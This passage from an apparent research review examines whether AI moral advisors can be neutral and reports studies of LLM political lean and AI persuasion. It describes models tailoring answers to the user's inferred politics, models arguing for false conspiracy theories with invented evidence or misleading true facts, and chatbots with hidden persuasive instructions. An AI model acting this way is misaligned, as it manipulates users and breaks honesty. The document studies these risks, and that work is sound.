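A critic might accept that the advisor is neutral but object to that neutrality. If no moral value defines progress, the training only makes people better at arguing for whatever they already want. It would produce sophists, the professional teachers of ancient Greece whom Plato accused of caring more about winning arguments than about truth. Lara replies that consistency, precision and accurate facts already rule out many widely accepted moral positions. Several acceptable but irreconcilable positions would remain, and he welcomes this because people choose more freely when they can see all the defensible options.

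Lara gives no examples of positions that his standards would exclude, and they probably exclude fewer than he thinks. Requiring accurate facts excludes a good deal, such as any defence of slavery that relies on false claims about race. Requiring consistency excludes only combinations of beliefs. Someone who holds two incompatible views can become consistent by giving up either one, and a clever egoist may already be consistent.

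Lara's pluralism suggests a weaker claim, that an advisor need only be neutral among *reasonable* views. This is much easier to defend. Nobody needs an advisor that treats slavery as an open question, and Eleanor would still have one that takes no side on meat. But it is hard to decide which views are reasonable. If a view only has to be consistent, precise and factually accurate, a racist's views could qualify as long as he has no false beliefs about biology. If it has to meet some further condition, the designer must make a moral judgment to choose that condition. That seems acceptable if the designer tells users what the condition is, but the designer can then no longer claim that the advisor assumes no moral view.

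Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, let the public decide what counts as neutral. They measure the average approval of a response, from 0 to 1, in each of two groups with opposing views on an issue, and call these averages *s*₁ and *s*₂. They discard any response if another would please one group more without pleasing the other less. The neutral response is the remaining one with the smallest gap, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. They had 7,434 Americans rate AI responses on 20 issues, including abortion and gun control. Responses with one paragraph for each side averaged 0.68 among conservatives and 0.69 among liberals, only slightly below the 0.75 or so that people gave to responses arguing for their own side. Some participants objected to hearing the other side at all, including one who wrote "There are not two sides of this coin" about school vouchers.

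This definition has the great advantage of being measurable, but it depends on what people currently think. If researchers had polled voters in Huck's Missouri, a response about slavery would have met the definition only if slaveholders could approve of it. Equal approval also does not guarantee equal influence, since both sides might approve of a conversation that changed only one side's views.

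### Reflective equilibrium and the order of revision

Rawls later developed his 1951 procedure into the method of *reflective equilibrium* in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with her considered judgments, which she makes calmly and confidently, such as that slavery is wrong. She then looks for principles that would account for them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she revises whichever she finds less credible after reflection, and she repeats this until her principles and judgments fit together. In the "wide" version, she also considers rival moral theories and the arguments for them. A Socratic advisor that checks for consistency and explains what the main theories imply would take its users through a similar process.

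An old objection is that the result of good reasoning depends on where a person starts. Schaefer and Savulescu discuss a reading of Huck's story in which he believes he ought to return Jim, and only sympathy for his friend stops him. If Huck had reasoned better, he might have dismissed his sympathy as a bias and turned Jim in. They reply that knowing more about race and imagining Jim's suffering would push him the other way. They add that removing contradictions should help on the whole unless people systematically correct their beliefs in the wrong direction, which they see no good reason to expect. But Huck learned his principles from a society in which nearly everybody made the same mistake, and people raised in such a society might well keep giving up the wrong belief.

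The order in which a person examines her beliefs can matter too. Suppose Eleanor believes three things, with different degrees of confidence out of 100:

- Eating bacon is fine (60).
- Making animals suffer for human pleasure is wrong (70).
- Her grandfather does nothing wrong when he goes fishing for fun (80).

If pigs and fish suffer, the principle about suffering conflicts with both of the other beliefs. Suppose that whenever Eleanor notices a conflict, she gives up the belief she is less sure of. If the advisor asks about bacon first, she decides that eating it is wrong. When it then asks about fishing, she gives up the principle. If it asks about fishing first, she gives up the principle, so the question about bacon no longer reveals a conflict and she keeps eating it. She starts with the same beliefs and answers the same two questions in both conversations, but the order of the questions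 determines whether she ends up rejecting bacon.

A defender of Rawls can fairly say that Eleanor hasn't reached equilibrium in the first conversation. She rejected bacon because of a principle she no longer holds, so she ought to reconsider. An advisor that returned to abandoned beliefs would remove this effect. But it wouldn't help when she is equally sure of two conflicting beliefs, because the method gives no way to choose between them, or if defending a belief early in the conversation made her more attached to it. Real conversations also end when the user gets tired or has to leave, often well before all their beliefs fit together.

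Logic and accurate facts remain just as useful despite this objection. The philosopher Joseph Raz rejects reflective equilibrium but, as Schaefer and Savulescu point out, still accepts logical constraints and the need to avoid bias. But the objection means that two people who start with the same beliefs and reason equally well can reach different conclusions because an advisor took them through those beliefs differently.

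### The leanings of language models

Even if a designer removed every moral assumption from the advisor's instructions, the advisor would still run on a language model, which has leanings from its training. Political leanings are the best studied. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 ratings by 10,007 Americans of answers from 24 models. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. A year later, Stray and colleagues found the same lean in the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, though not Grok. The lean was largest for GPT, whose answers averaged 0.72 with liberals and 0.60 with conservatives. On some issues, such as school vouchers, most of the models leaned the other way.

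Instructions help with this. The Polarization Research Lab found that a simple request for neutrality significantly reduced the lean people perceived, particularly among Republicans. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the prompt for one paragraph per side almost eliminated GPT's gap. But instructions don't work on every bias. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that telling models to be "neutral and unbiased" hardly reduced their tendency to favour themselves over rival models.

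Some of the measured political lean comes from the tests. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found a considerable left-wing lean in 11 models, but also that the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, exaggerates it for some of them. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) points out that a model cannot give a balanced answer to a questionnaire that forces it to agree or disagree. The model in that study wrote balanced text for all 84 prompts, although its internal activity still distinguished partisan positions. Balanced text is therefore poor evidence that a model has no remaining leanings that could affect its behaviour in other tasks.

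The user's language also matters. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write for, against and simply "about" 14 topics in 16 languages. They measured where each model's "about" passages fell between its own two sides. Language and its interactions accounted for 62 percent of the systematic variation, and the choice of model for only 12 percent. Most of the total variation, 88 percent, came from differences among prompts in the same language on the same topic. The prompts did not ask for neutrality, so the study shows where models' passages fall when nobody tells them to be balanced. A separate comparison found that models sometimes helped one side more than the other, usually the side in favour of the policy.

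A model's political lean also depends on who it takes the user to be. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree. By default, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. When the user identified as a conservative Republican, this fell to between 14 and 43 percent. This is awkward for the Socratic design, because letting the user speak first gives the model an early clue about what she would like to hear. An advisor that avoided challenging opinions it expected her to hold would fail to examine them, even if it had no fixed political lean.

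The models' moral leanings look more uniform. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had ten American and Chinese models choose between actions that expressed different values. The models' priorities were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of that spread is noise, because each person answered only about 110 questions and most of the models answered all 15,000. On average, the models ranked the values much as people did (a correlation of 0.99). Their advice would therefore suit a typical person fairly well, but someone with unusual values could not expect to find a different outlook by switching to another company's chatbot.

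*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that most models' moral verdicts closely matched those of the human majority, but that models and people tended to base their verdicts on different moral grounds. *MoReBench* reports that models are partial to Kant's ethics and to act utilitarianism, which judges each action by its consequences. Both theories have a single supreme principle, so Lara and Deckers's request for an ultimate criterion already favours them. The difference in grounds might hardly matter for an advisor that gives verdicts, but a Socratic advisor works with reasons. Even if its system prompt forbids verdicts, it can still ask mainly about the reasons that its training has made prominent.

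## How conversations with AI change factual and political beliefs

A model's leanings would matter little if conversations with it hardly changed what people think. Before 2024, there was some reason to expect little change, at least in strongly held beliefs. Many psychologists thought people believe conspiracy theories because the theories satisfy a need, such as for certainty or control, so evidence would do little to change their minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that believers had never heard good enough counterevidence to their own reasons for believing.

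### The conspiracy experiments and their correction

Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and to explain what had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Across two studies, 2,190 people who believed their theory then talked to the model for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. For the treatment group, the researchers put each person's reasons and rating in the system prompt and instructed the model to persuade them to abandon the theory. The control group talked with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

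In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (*d* = 1.15). In the second, it fell by 12.3 points more (*d* = 0.79). Belief fell by about 20 percent of its initial level in the treatment groups and by 1 to 3 percent in the control groups, so regression to the mean explains very little of the change. More than a quarter of the treated people in the first study ended below the midpoint of the scale. The effect was smaller, but still present, among people who said the theory was extremely important to their worldview. When the researchers asked the first study's participants again after ten days and after two months, belief had not rebounded significantly. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversations had not covered also fell slightly.

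A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims the model made in a representative set of conversations, and rated 127 true and one misleading. About 1 percent of participants had named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. The model did not significantly reduce their belief, even though it had the same instructions as in the other conversations. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only a couple of dozen people.

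In 2026 *Science*, which had published the article, issued an expression of concern. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers told the journal that a corrected analysis gave results of the same direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, which reduce the first study from 774 people to 748 and leave 2,044 people with complete ratings across both studies. The revised abstract still gives a fall in belief of about 20 percent that lasted two months. The figures of 16.8 and 12.3 points come from the original article, so the corrected ones may differ a little.

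The finding also has support outside this dataset. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced it in two experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) cite an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of such conversations in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. This is smaller than the effect in either original study, but still large for a conversation lasting a few minutes.

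### Evidence as the active ingredient

The original conversations mixed evidence with politeness, sympathy and encouragement to think critically, so any of these might have changed people's minds. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people to separate these possible causes. The effect persisted when people were warned that the model would try to change their minds, when they were asked to debate it, or when it kept its answers short. It also persisted when the model offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. The conversation failed only when the model had to persuade people without presenting counterevidence. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 160 people, too few to detect a small effect, but the evidence clearly accounted for most of the change in beliefs.

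This result suggests that an advisor can steer users without trying to persuade them. Lara and Deckers wanted their Socratic advisor to correct a user's factual mistakes. A model that only does this still chooses which facts to mention, and it can apparently change beliefs about as much as a model that tries to persuade.

People might also have accepted the evidence because it came from a machine they regarded as knowledgeable or impartial. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 people, some of whom thought they were talking to a human expert. The conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories in either case. In the original studies, however, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more. Hardly anyone can check a dozen claims during a conversation, so although participants gave up their theories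 because of the reasons they were given, they took the facts in those reasons largely on trust.

Evidence can also change beliefs that are closely tied to people's identity. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports an experiment with 1,224 American adults who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced their belief compared with two control conditions, and ADL describes the reduction as durable. Participants who had viewed Jews unfavourably also came to view them more favourably. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 American presidential election. One version of their chatbot tailored its arguments to the information people relied on, and another to their values. Both reduced belief, with no significant difference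 between them.

### When the conclusion is false

A persuasive advisor might be fairly safe if only good evidence persuades people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

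The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 points when it argued in favour, which was not a significant difference in size. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar changes, a fall of 12.9 points and a rise of 11.9, and hardly ever refused. Some findings did favour the truth. In the first experiment, 16 percent of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. A second conversation that corrected the false claims also left people believing the theory less than they had at the start.

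Participants gave higher ratings to the model that misled them. In the first two experiments, they said it told them more that was new to them, made stronger arguments and was less adversarial, and they did not find it more biased. One likely reason is that they had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a model that supported the theory was also agreeing with them. Designers who judge a moral advisor by asking users whether it seemed fair could easily miss this kind of steering.

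In the third experiment, the system prompt told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still reduced belief by about as much as before (11.0 points), but increased it by only 4.6 points. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it did not, and often argued against it instead. When it did comply, it could still mislead people with true statements by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which is called paltering. In the first two experiments, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about 11 points. Lara counted on accurate facts to exclude bad moral positions. These results suggest that requiring accuracy does restrain an advisor, but that one instructed to promote a bad position can get around the requirement by choosing which facts to present.

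The last experiment compared newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when the researchers told them to promote a theory and allowed them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory anyway, and belief fell by 14 points. So developers can train a model to resist instructions to mislead, but in early 2026 most leading developers had not done so.

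### Which strategies change political opinions

Facts alone seldom settle a political question, because people also disagree about what matters. The largest study of how models persuade people on such questions is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 policy statements. The model tried to increase the participant's agreement with the statement, and the researchers compared participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

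The researchers also randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies.

| Strategy | What the prompt told the model to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | Moved opinion by 8.34 points |
| Information | Present many facts and much evidence | 2.29 points more than basic |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative | At most 1.37 points more than basic |
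| Norms | Show that other people agree | At most 1.37 points more than basic |
| Debate | Combine techniques from parliamentary debates | At most 1.37 points more than basic |
| Free choice | Use any or none of the strategies | At most 1.37 points more than basic |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the user's own moral values | Significantly less than basic |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the user's views first, then argue | Significantly less than basic |

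The most persuasive strategies produced the most checkable claims per conversation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, but the strategies also differed in other ways, so adding a claim might not itself have that effect. Using information about the individual user, a common fear about AI persuasion, added less than half a point on average.

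The models made more claims under the information strategy, but a smaller share of those claims were accurate. Overall, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, accuracy was 78 percent under the other strategies and 62 percent under the information strategy. GPT-4.5 dropped from 70 to 56 percent in one study and from 82 to 72 percent in another. But the false claims do not seem to explain why the models were persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. A more likely explanation for the drop in accuracy is that a model prompted to produce a lot of evidence runs out of good evidence.

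The accuracy problem may also be worse for chatbots on one political side. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment before the 2024 American presidential election in which chatbots argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Talking with a pro-Trump chatbot for about six minutes moved Harris voters almost four points toward Trump. The right-leaning chatbots were more prone to misinformation than the left-leaning ones.

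### Questions compared with arguments

The poor result for deep canvassing matters most for a Socratic advisor. In deep canvassing, a campaigner asks a voter about her views and experiences, listens without judging, and often tells a personal story before making a case. Human canvassers have used it to reduce prejudice against transgender people, and the effect lasted at least three months. If a model is less persuasive with this method than when it is simply told to persuade, asking questions may be a weak way to steer people.

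The experiment gives this idea only limited support. The prompt combined questions with later arguments, so no group received questions alone. Conversations averaged about nine minutes and were limited to ten turns, so each turn spent listening left less room for evidence. A human canvasser can also talk about her own experiences, whereas a model has to invent them or leave them out. And a strategy that is less effective than one that moves opinion by more than eight points can still move people a good deal.

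PsyPost (2026) describes an experiment that directly compared questions with arguments. One chatbot asked reflective questions meant to help people talk themselves into a new position, while others presented the case in different ways. The researchers checked that every version contained the same facts and claims. With each version, people moved roughly 2.5 to 4 points toward the opposing view. Questions therefore seem to have much the same effect as arguments when they carry the same claims, and the benefit of asking questions may come mostly from making fewer claims.

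A model can also use questions to lead someone toward a conclusion chosen in advance. *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to increase support for transgender rights. The model followed the stages of deep canvassing and appealed to the moral values that each participant had endorsed in a questionnaire. In one conversation, a participant says they were uncomfortable with transgender people at first but got used to those they knew. The model responds approvingly and asks whether transgender people deserve the same respect and fairness as everyone else. When the participant agrees, it brings up access to bathrooms as a matter of fairness, then suggests contacting lawmakers. Each time the participant agrees, the next step becomes harder to reject, and they cannot easily tell that the conclusion was already chosen when the conversation began.

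Of the 2,877 people in the experiment, those who had this conversation rated transgender people about 4 to 5 points more warmly on a scale of 0 to 100 than those who had no conversation. About 12 percent of the treatment group dropped out, compared with 1.5 percent of the control group, but the result held after several statistical corrections for this. Ratings changed more when the model's moral framing matched the person's own values, but this is only a correlation, and it conflicts somewhat with the weak result for moral reframing in the British study. Every treated person heard both questions and arguments, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

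### AI against expert persuaders

Since these strategies were tested, researchers have compared models with stronger forms of persuasion, and the models themselves may have become more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people. Of the seven models tested, Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

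*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people who had a strong incentive to win. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a control conversation, the models moved opinion by about 13 points, the debaters by 8.3, the best performers from an online persuasion tournament by 7.2, the canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary online workers by 4.7. After studying and practising against the AI that beat them, the debaters moved opinion by 9.7 points, which was not a significant improvement.

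The AI's advantage over the coached debaters seems to come mostly from speed. The AI wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage disappeared. A Socratic advisor that asks one short question at a time would lose this advantage too. But the slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as coached debaters who were among the best in the world, so brevity alone is a modest safeguard.

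Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (*r* = 0.05). Lara's proposal to let users ask where a claim comes from would help only if they suspected that something was wrong.

The models could also influence how much people gave to charity. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7p, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21p.

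### Covert argument in everyday use

Almost all of these experiments paid people to discuss a particular subject with a model that argued for one side. People who use a chatbot to plan holidays and write emails may never discuss such subjects with it. To find out how much this matters, Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants used the same chatbot without these instructions, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly challenged their view.

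Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts would have changed support by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, although the effect on the full three-question measure was barely statistically significant.

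The chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up basic income, even though the researchers had picked a topic related to jobs and money and later added features to encourage talk about economics. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten people in the covert group never saw it mentioned. This rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, because even among people who did receive the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The mentions were also brief, which gave the model little chance to persuade. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words in the covert conversations, compared with 212 words in the open one.

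Some users noticed the covert persuasion. Compared with the control group, people in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. This gives companies a commercial reason not to persuade users covertly.

These results are reassuring about general-purpose chatbots, but less so about moral advisors. Someone who asks an advisor about eating meat has raised the contested question herself and expects to discuss it for several minutes. If a designer had secretly favoured one answer, the conversation would have a hidden purpose, as in the covert condition, and would be sustained, as in the open one.

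A smaller test by Velez and colleagues comes closer to this case. During the four weeks before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to present a more positive view of it or to give a balanced account of its advantages and disadvantages. The positive version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. That is about half the effect of the open conversation on basic income and about five times the effect of the eight weeks of covert remarks. These ratios are rough because the topics and comparison groups differed.

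### How long the changes last

Follow-ups give very different answers about durability.

| Study and subject | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues (2024), a conspiracy theory the participant believed | 16.8 points | No significant decline after 10 days or 2 months |
| Crabtree and colleagues, warmth toward transgender people | 3.9 points | 1.7 points after 1 week, not significant |
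| Velez and colleagues, social media | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 standard deviations after 3 weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), British policy issues, GPT-4o | About 10 points | 36 to 42 percent of the effect after 1 month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), British policy issues, AI persuaders | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), British policy issues, human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points after 5 to 10 months, not significant |

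The result on transgender rights is somewhat unclear because fewer than half of the participants answered the second survey, a week later. By then, the effect on warmth had fallen by more than half, and the effect on willingness to sign a petition or take similar action had almost vanished. The estimated effect on agreement with statements about equal rights hardly changed, going from 0.088 to 0.087 on the researchers' index. The second estimate was no longer statistically significant, mainly because the smaller sample made it less precise.

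The contrast between conspiracy theories and policy opinions is harder to dismiss. A conspiracy theory is a factual claim, and a person who learns that her main evidence for it was wrong still has that reason for doubt two months later. Her opinion about a tax depends on many considerations, and friends and newspapers keep reminding her of the ones that support her original view. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. The studies also used different models and measures. The believers in conspiracy theories chose the subject and gave the reasons that the model then addressed, while the British participants discussed an issue the researchers assigned.

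If the explanation is right, how long a moral advisor's effects last should depend on what it changes. Learning that fish probably feel pain might affect Eleanor's view of fishing for years. The effect of a conversation that only made her feel more strongly about the pain she already knew of might wear off in a week.

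## How AI advice changes moral judgments, and whether people follow reasons or defer

Two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers argued for the sacrifice and others argued against it, although the questions differed only in wording. The researchers then tested whether people would follow this advice anyway (*ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, 2023).

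Each participant read one of the answers and judged a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In the bridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the stranger. The advice influenced judgments of both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. After reading ChatGPT's argument for the sacrifice, 63 percent of participants thought it right to push the stranger, compared with 25 percent after reading its argument against. The gap widened to 72 versus 17 percent when the researchers attributed the same answers to a "moral advisor", but the difference between the two sources was not quite statistically significant.

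Eighty percent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, but only 67 percent thought the same of the other participants. The judgments participants said they would have made without the advice still depended on which advice they had read, which means many participants must have been wrong about themselves.

Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of their 1,851 participants who could afterwards identify both the advisor and its advice. They had planned this restriction in advance, and it makes sense for studying people who took in the advice. The effect on all participants, including those who skimmed the advice, was probably smaller.

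Inconsistent advice at least pushes users in different directions. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, put each dilemma 1,000 times to two OpenAI models from 2024. GPT-4o favoured diverting the trolley in 42 percent of its answers and opposed it in 31 percent, while o1-mini, a model that reasons before answering, favoured it in 99 percent. o1-mini also recommended pushing the stranger in 40 percent of its answers, which GPT-4o never did. The test used one wording per dilemma and is weak evidence about current models, but it shows that an update can turn more or less random influence into influence in one direction.

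### Advice with and without an argument

ChatGPT's influence may come from the arguments it gives. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested this in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), using a preregistered experiment, whose plan they recorded publicly beforehand. They took two of ChatGPT's old answers and, for about half of the participants, deleted everything except the recommendation. All 1,269 people in the analysis judged the bridge version.

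| Source and form of the advice | Thought pushing was right after advice to push | Thought pushing was right after advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

Deleting the argument made no significant difference to whether participants followed the advice, whichever source it came from. Participants did notice the arguments, because they rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible with one (3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6) than without (3.29). Everyone received advice, so the table shows the gap between opposite recommendations, not how far either one moved people from what they would have thought on their own.

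Krügel and colleagues suggest that moral dilemmas are distressing and that any advice offers an easy way out, which people justify to themselves afterwards. They point out that people who followed ChatGPT credited it with less moral authority than the moral advisor, yet found its advice more plausible, even though the texts were identical. They think people who couldn't appeal to the advisor's authority convinced themselves that the advice was good. That is possible, but people may also expect less of a chatbot and so judge its sensible advice more generously. *Justification optional* (2026), the published version of the article, is more cautious and proposes only that advice might offer an easy escape.

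*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) provides some independent support for the idea of escape. In two studies with 1,925 people, those who were more afraid of being wrong were more easily influenced by both ChatGPT and experts. People's trust in AI was unrelated to how much it influenced them. Advice had less influence on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions.

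### The promised laptop

Landes and colleagues used everyday dilemmas in three experiments with people in Britain. For example, you have agreed to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, and then discover that you could get $300 for it online.

In the first, 189 people read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers attributed half of it to "Frederick Shields", supposedly a philosopher with a PhD. The selfish advice about the laptop mentioned market opportunity and the uses of an extra $100, while the altruistic advice mentioned trust and keeping one's word. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read altruistic advice. Participants rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT, but advice attributed to him was no more persuasive.

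In the second experiment, 490 people answered a dilemma, asked a chatbot called AdviceAI about other problems, and then answered the dilemma again after seeing its advice. For half of them, hidden instructions made AdviceAI give useless answers about the other problems. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated this version 71 points lower on a 100-point scale than the useful one. Yet when both versions gave the same advice about the original dilemma, they were about equally persuasive.

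Answers in this experiment changed by 18.5 points on average, counting movement both toward and away from the advice. The statistical model that Landes and colleagues fitted to their data implies a net movement toward the advice of about 18 points when it was selfish and 6 to 11 points when it was altruistic. People probably leaned toward keeping the promise before they saw any advice, so altruistic advice may have had less room to move their answers.

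In the third experiment, AdviceAI gave all 663 people useful answers to their earlier questions and then recommended the selfish option. One group saw the original reasons. A second saw a recommendation to sell the laptop for more money without reasons, followed by a neutral restatement of the situation to make the text equally long. A third saw absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200, and that "fortune-telling squirrels" approved of the higher price.

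The bare recommendation moved people 6.9 points toward selling for more. The absurd reasons moved them 6.9 points the other way, but the researchers had not predicted this effect and advise caution about it. The good reasons were not significantly more persuasive than giving no reasons.

Landes and colleagues infer that people partly defer to the chatbot. People treat its recommendation to sell as one reason to sell, alongside whatever else they believe, but disregard it if the advice contains an obvious mistake. The researchers call this a "seems good enough" attitude and compare it to running code after a quick glance, without working out whether it is correct. If they are right, the advice gives people little of the moral understanding that a good advisor is supposed to develop.

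In a dissertation reporting four studies, Wolff found no meaningful difference between the influence of AI and human advisors, and concluded that people use AI advice to save effort. People were more likely to revise a decision when they found the advice helpful.

### Deference or reasons of one's own

A bare recommendation may also work so well because people supply the reasons themselves. The text without reasons still told people that they could sell the laptop "for more money" and repeated both prices, so anyone could work out the case for selling. The original reasons added little to that case beyond some ways to spend $100 and an assurance that the uncle would understand. A participant might have read the recommendation, thought again about the money, and decided that it mattered more than she had first assumed. The same could have happened in the bridge experiment, where everyone can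 see that five lives are more than one.

The second experiment favours the explanation that the recommendation worked mainly by drawing attention to one side of the question. The chatbot's recommendation had about as much influence when the chatbot had just given bad advice, such as prescribing interpretive dance, as when it had not. If people were treating its word as evidence, the bad advice should have reduced its influence, but a reminder is equally useful from a bad source. Landes and colleagues answer that people judge each piece of advice separately. That is possible, but it would be odd for people to rely on an advisor's word while ignoring its record.

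The results with absurd reasons suggest that people defer to the advice rather than think of their own reasons for it. The people who read about squirrels also saw both prices, so they could have thought of the same reason to sell, but they moved toward keeping the promise. They may have stopped trusting the recommendation, as Landes and colleagues believe. They may also have concluded that there were no better arguments for selling, or have been too distracted by the text to think about the money. People who saw good reasons were more likely to report rethinking their answer than people who saw none, which also suggests that the bare recommendation did not prompt much thinking. But people are poor judges of what influenced them, as the trolley experiment showed.

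The result is also less precise than "no more persuasive" suggests. The published averages imply that people who saw good reasons moved about 10 points, compared with about 7 for those who saw none. A rough calculation from the same statistics suggests that good reasons could have added between zero and about 7 points, and the upper end would have doubled the effect. No group answered twice without advice, so second thoughts could explain an unknown part of the movement.

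A better test would give some people the considerations without a recommendation, and others a recommendation they know came from a coin toss. It would also use dilemmas in which the decisive reason is hard to guess. The experiments on conspiracy theories come close to this last condition, because believers could not have supplied the counterevidence themselves, and conversations without it failed to persuade them. So people do respond to reasons that are new to them. In familiar dilemmas, they may already know most of the arguments, and a verdict may be enough to change their judgment.

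If people defer to AI advice, a Socratic advisor gives up its main source of influence by withholding its verdict. But if a verdict works by reminding people of one side's reasons, a well-chosen question could have the same effect.

### Whether the changes last

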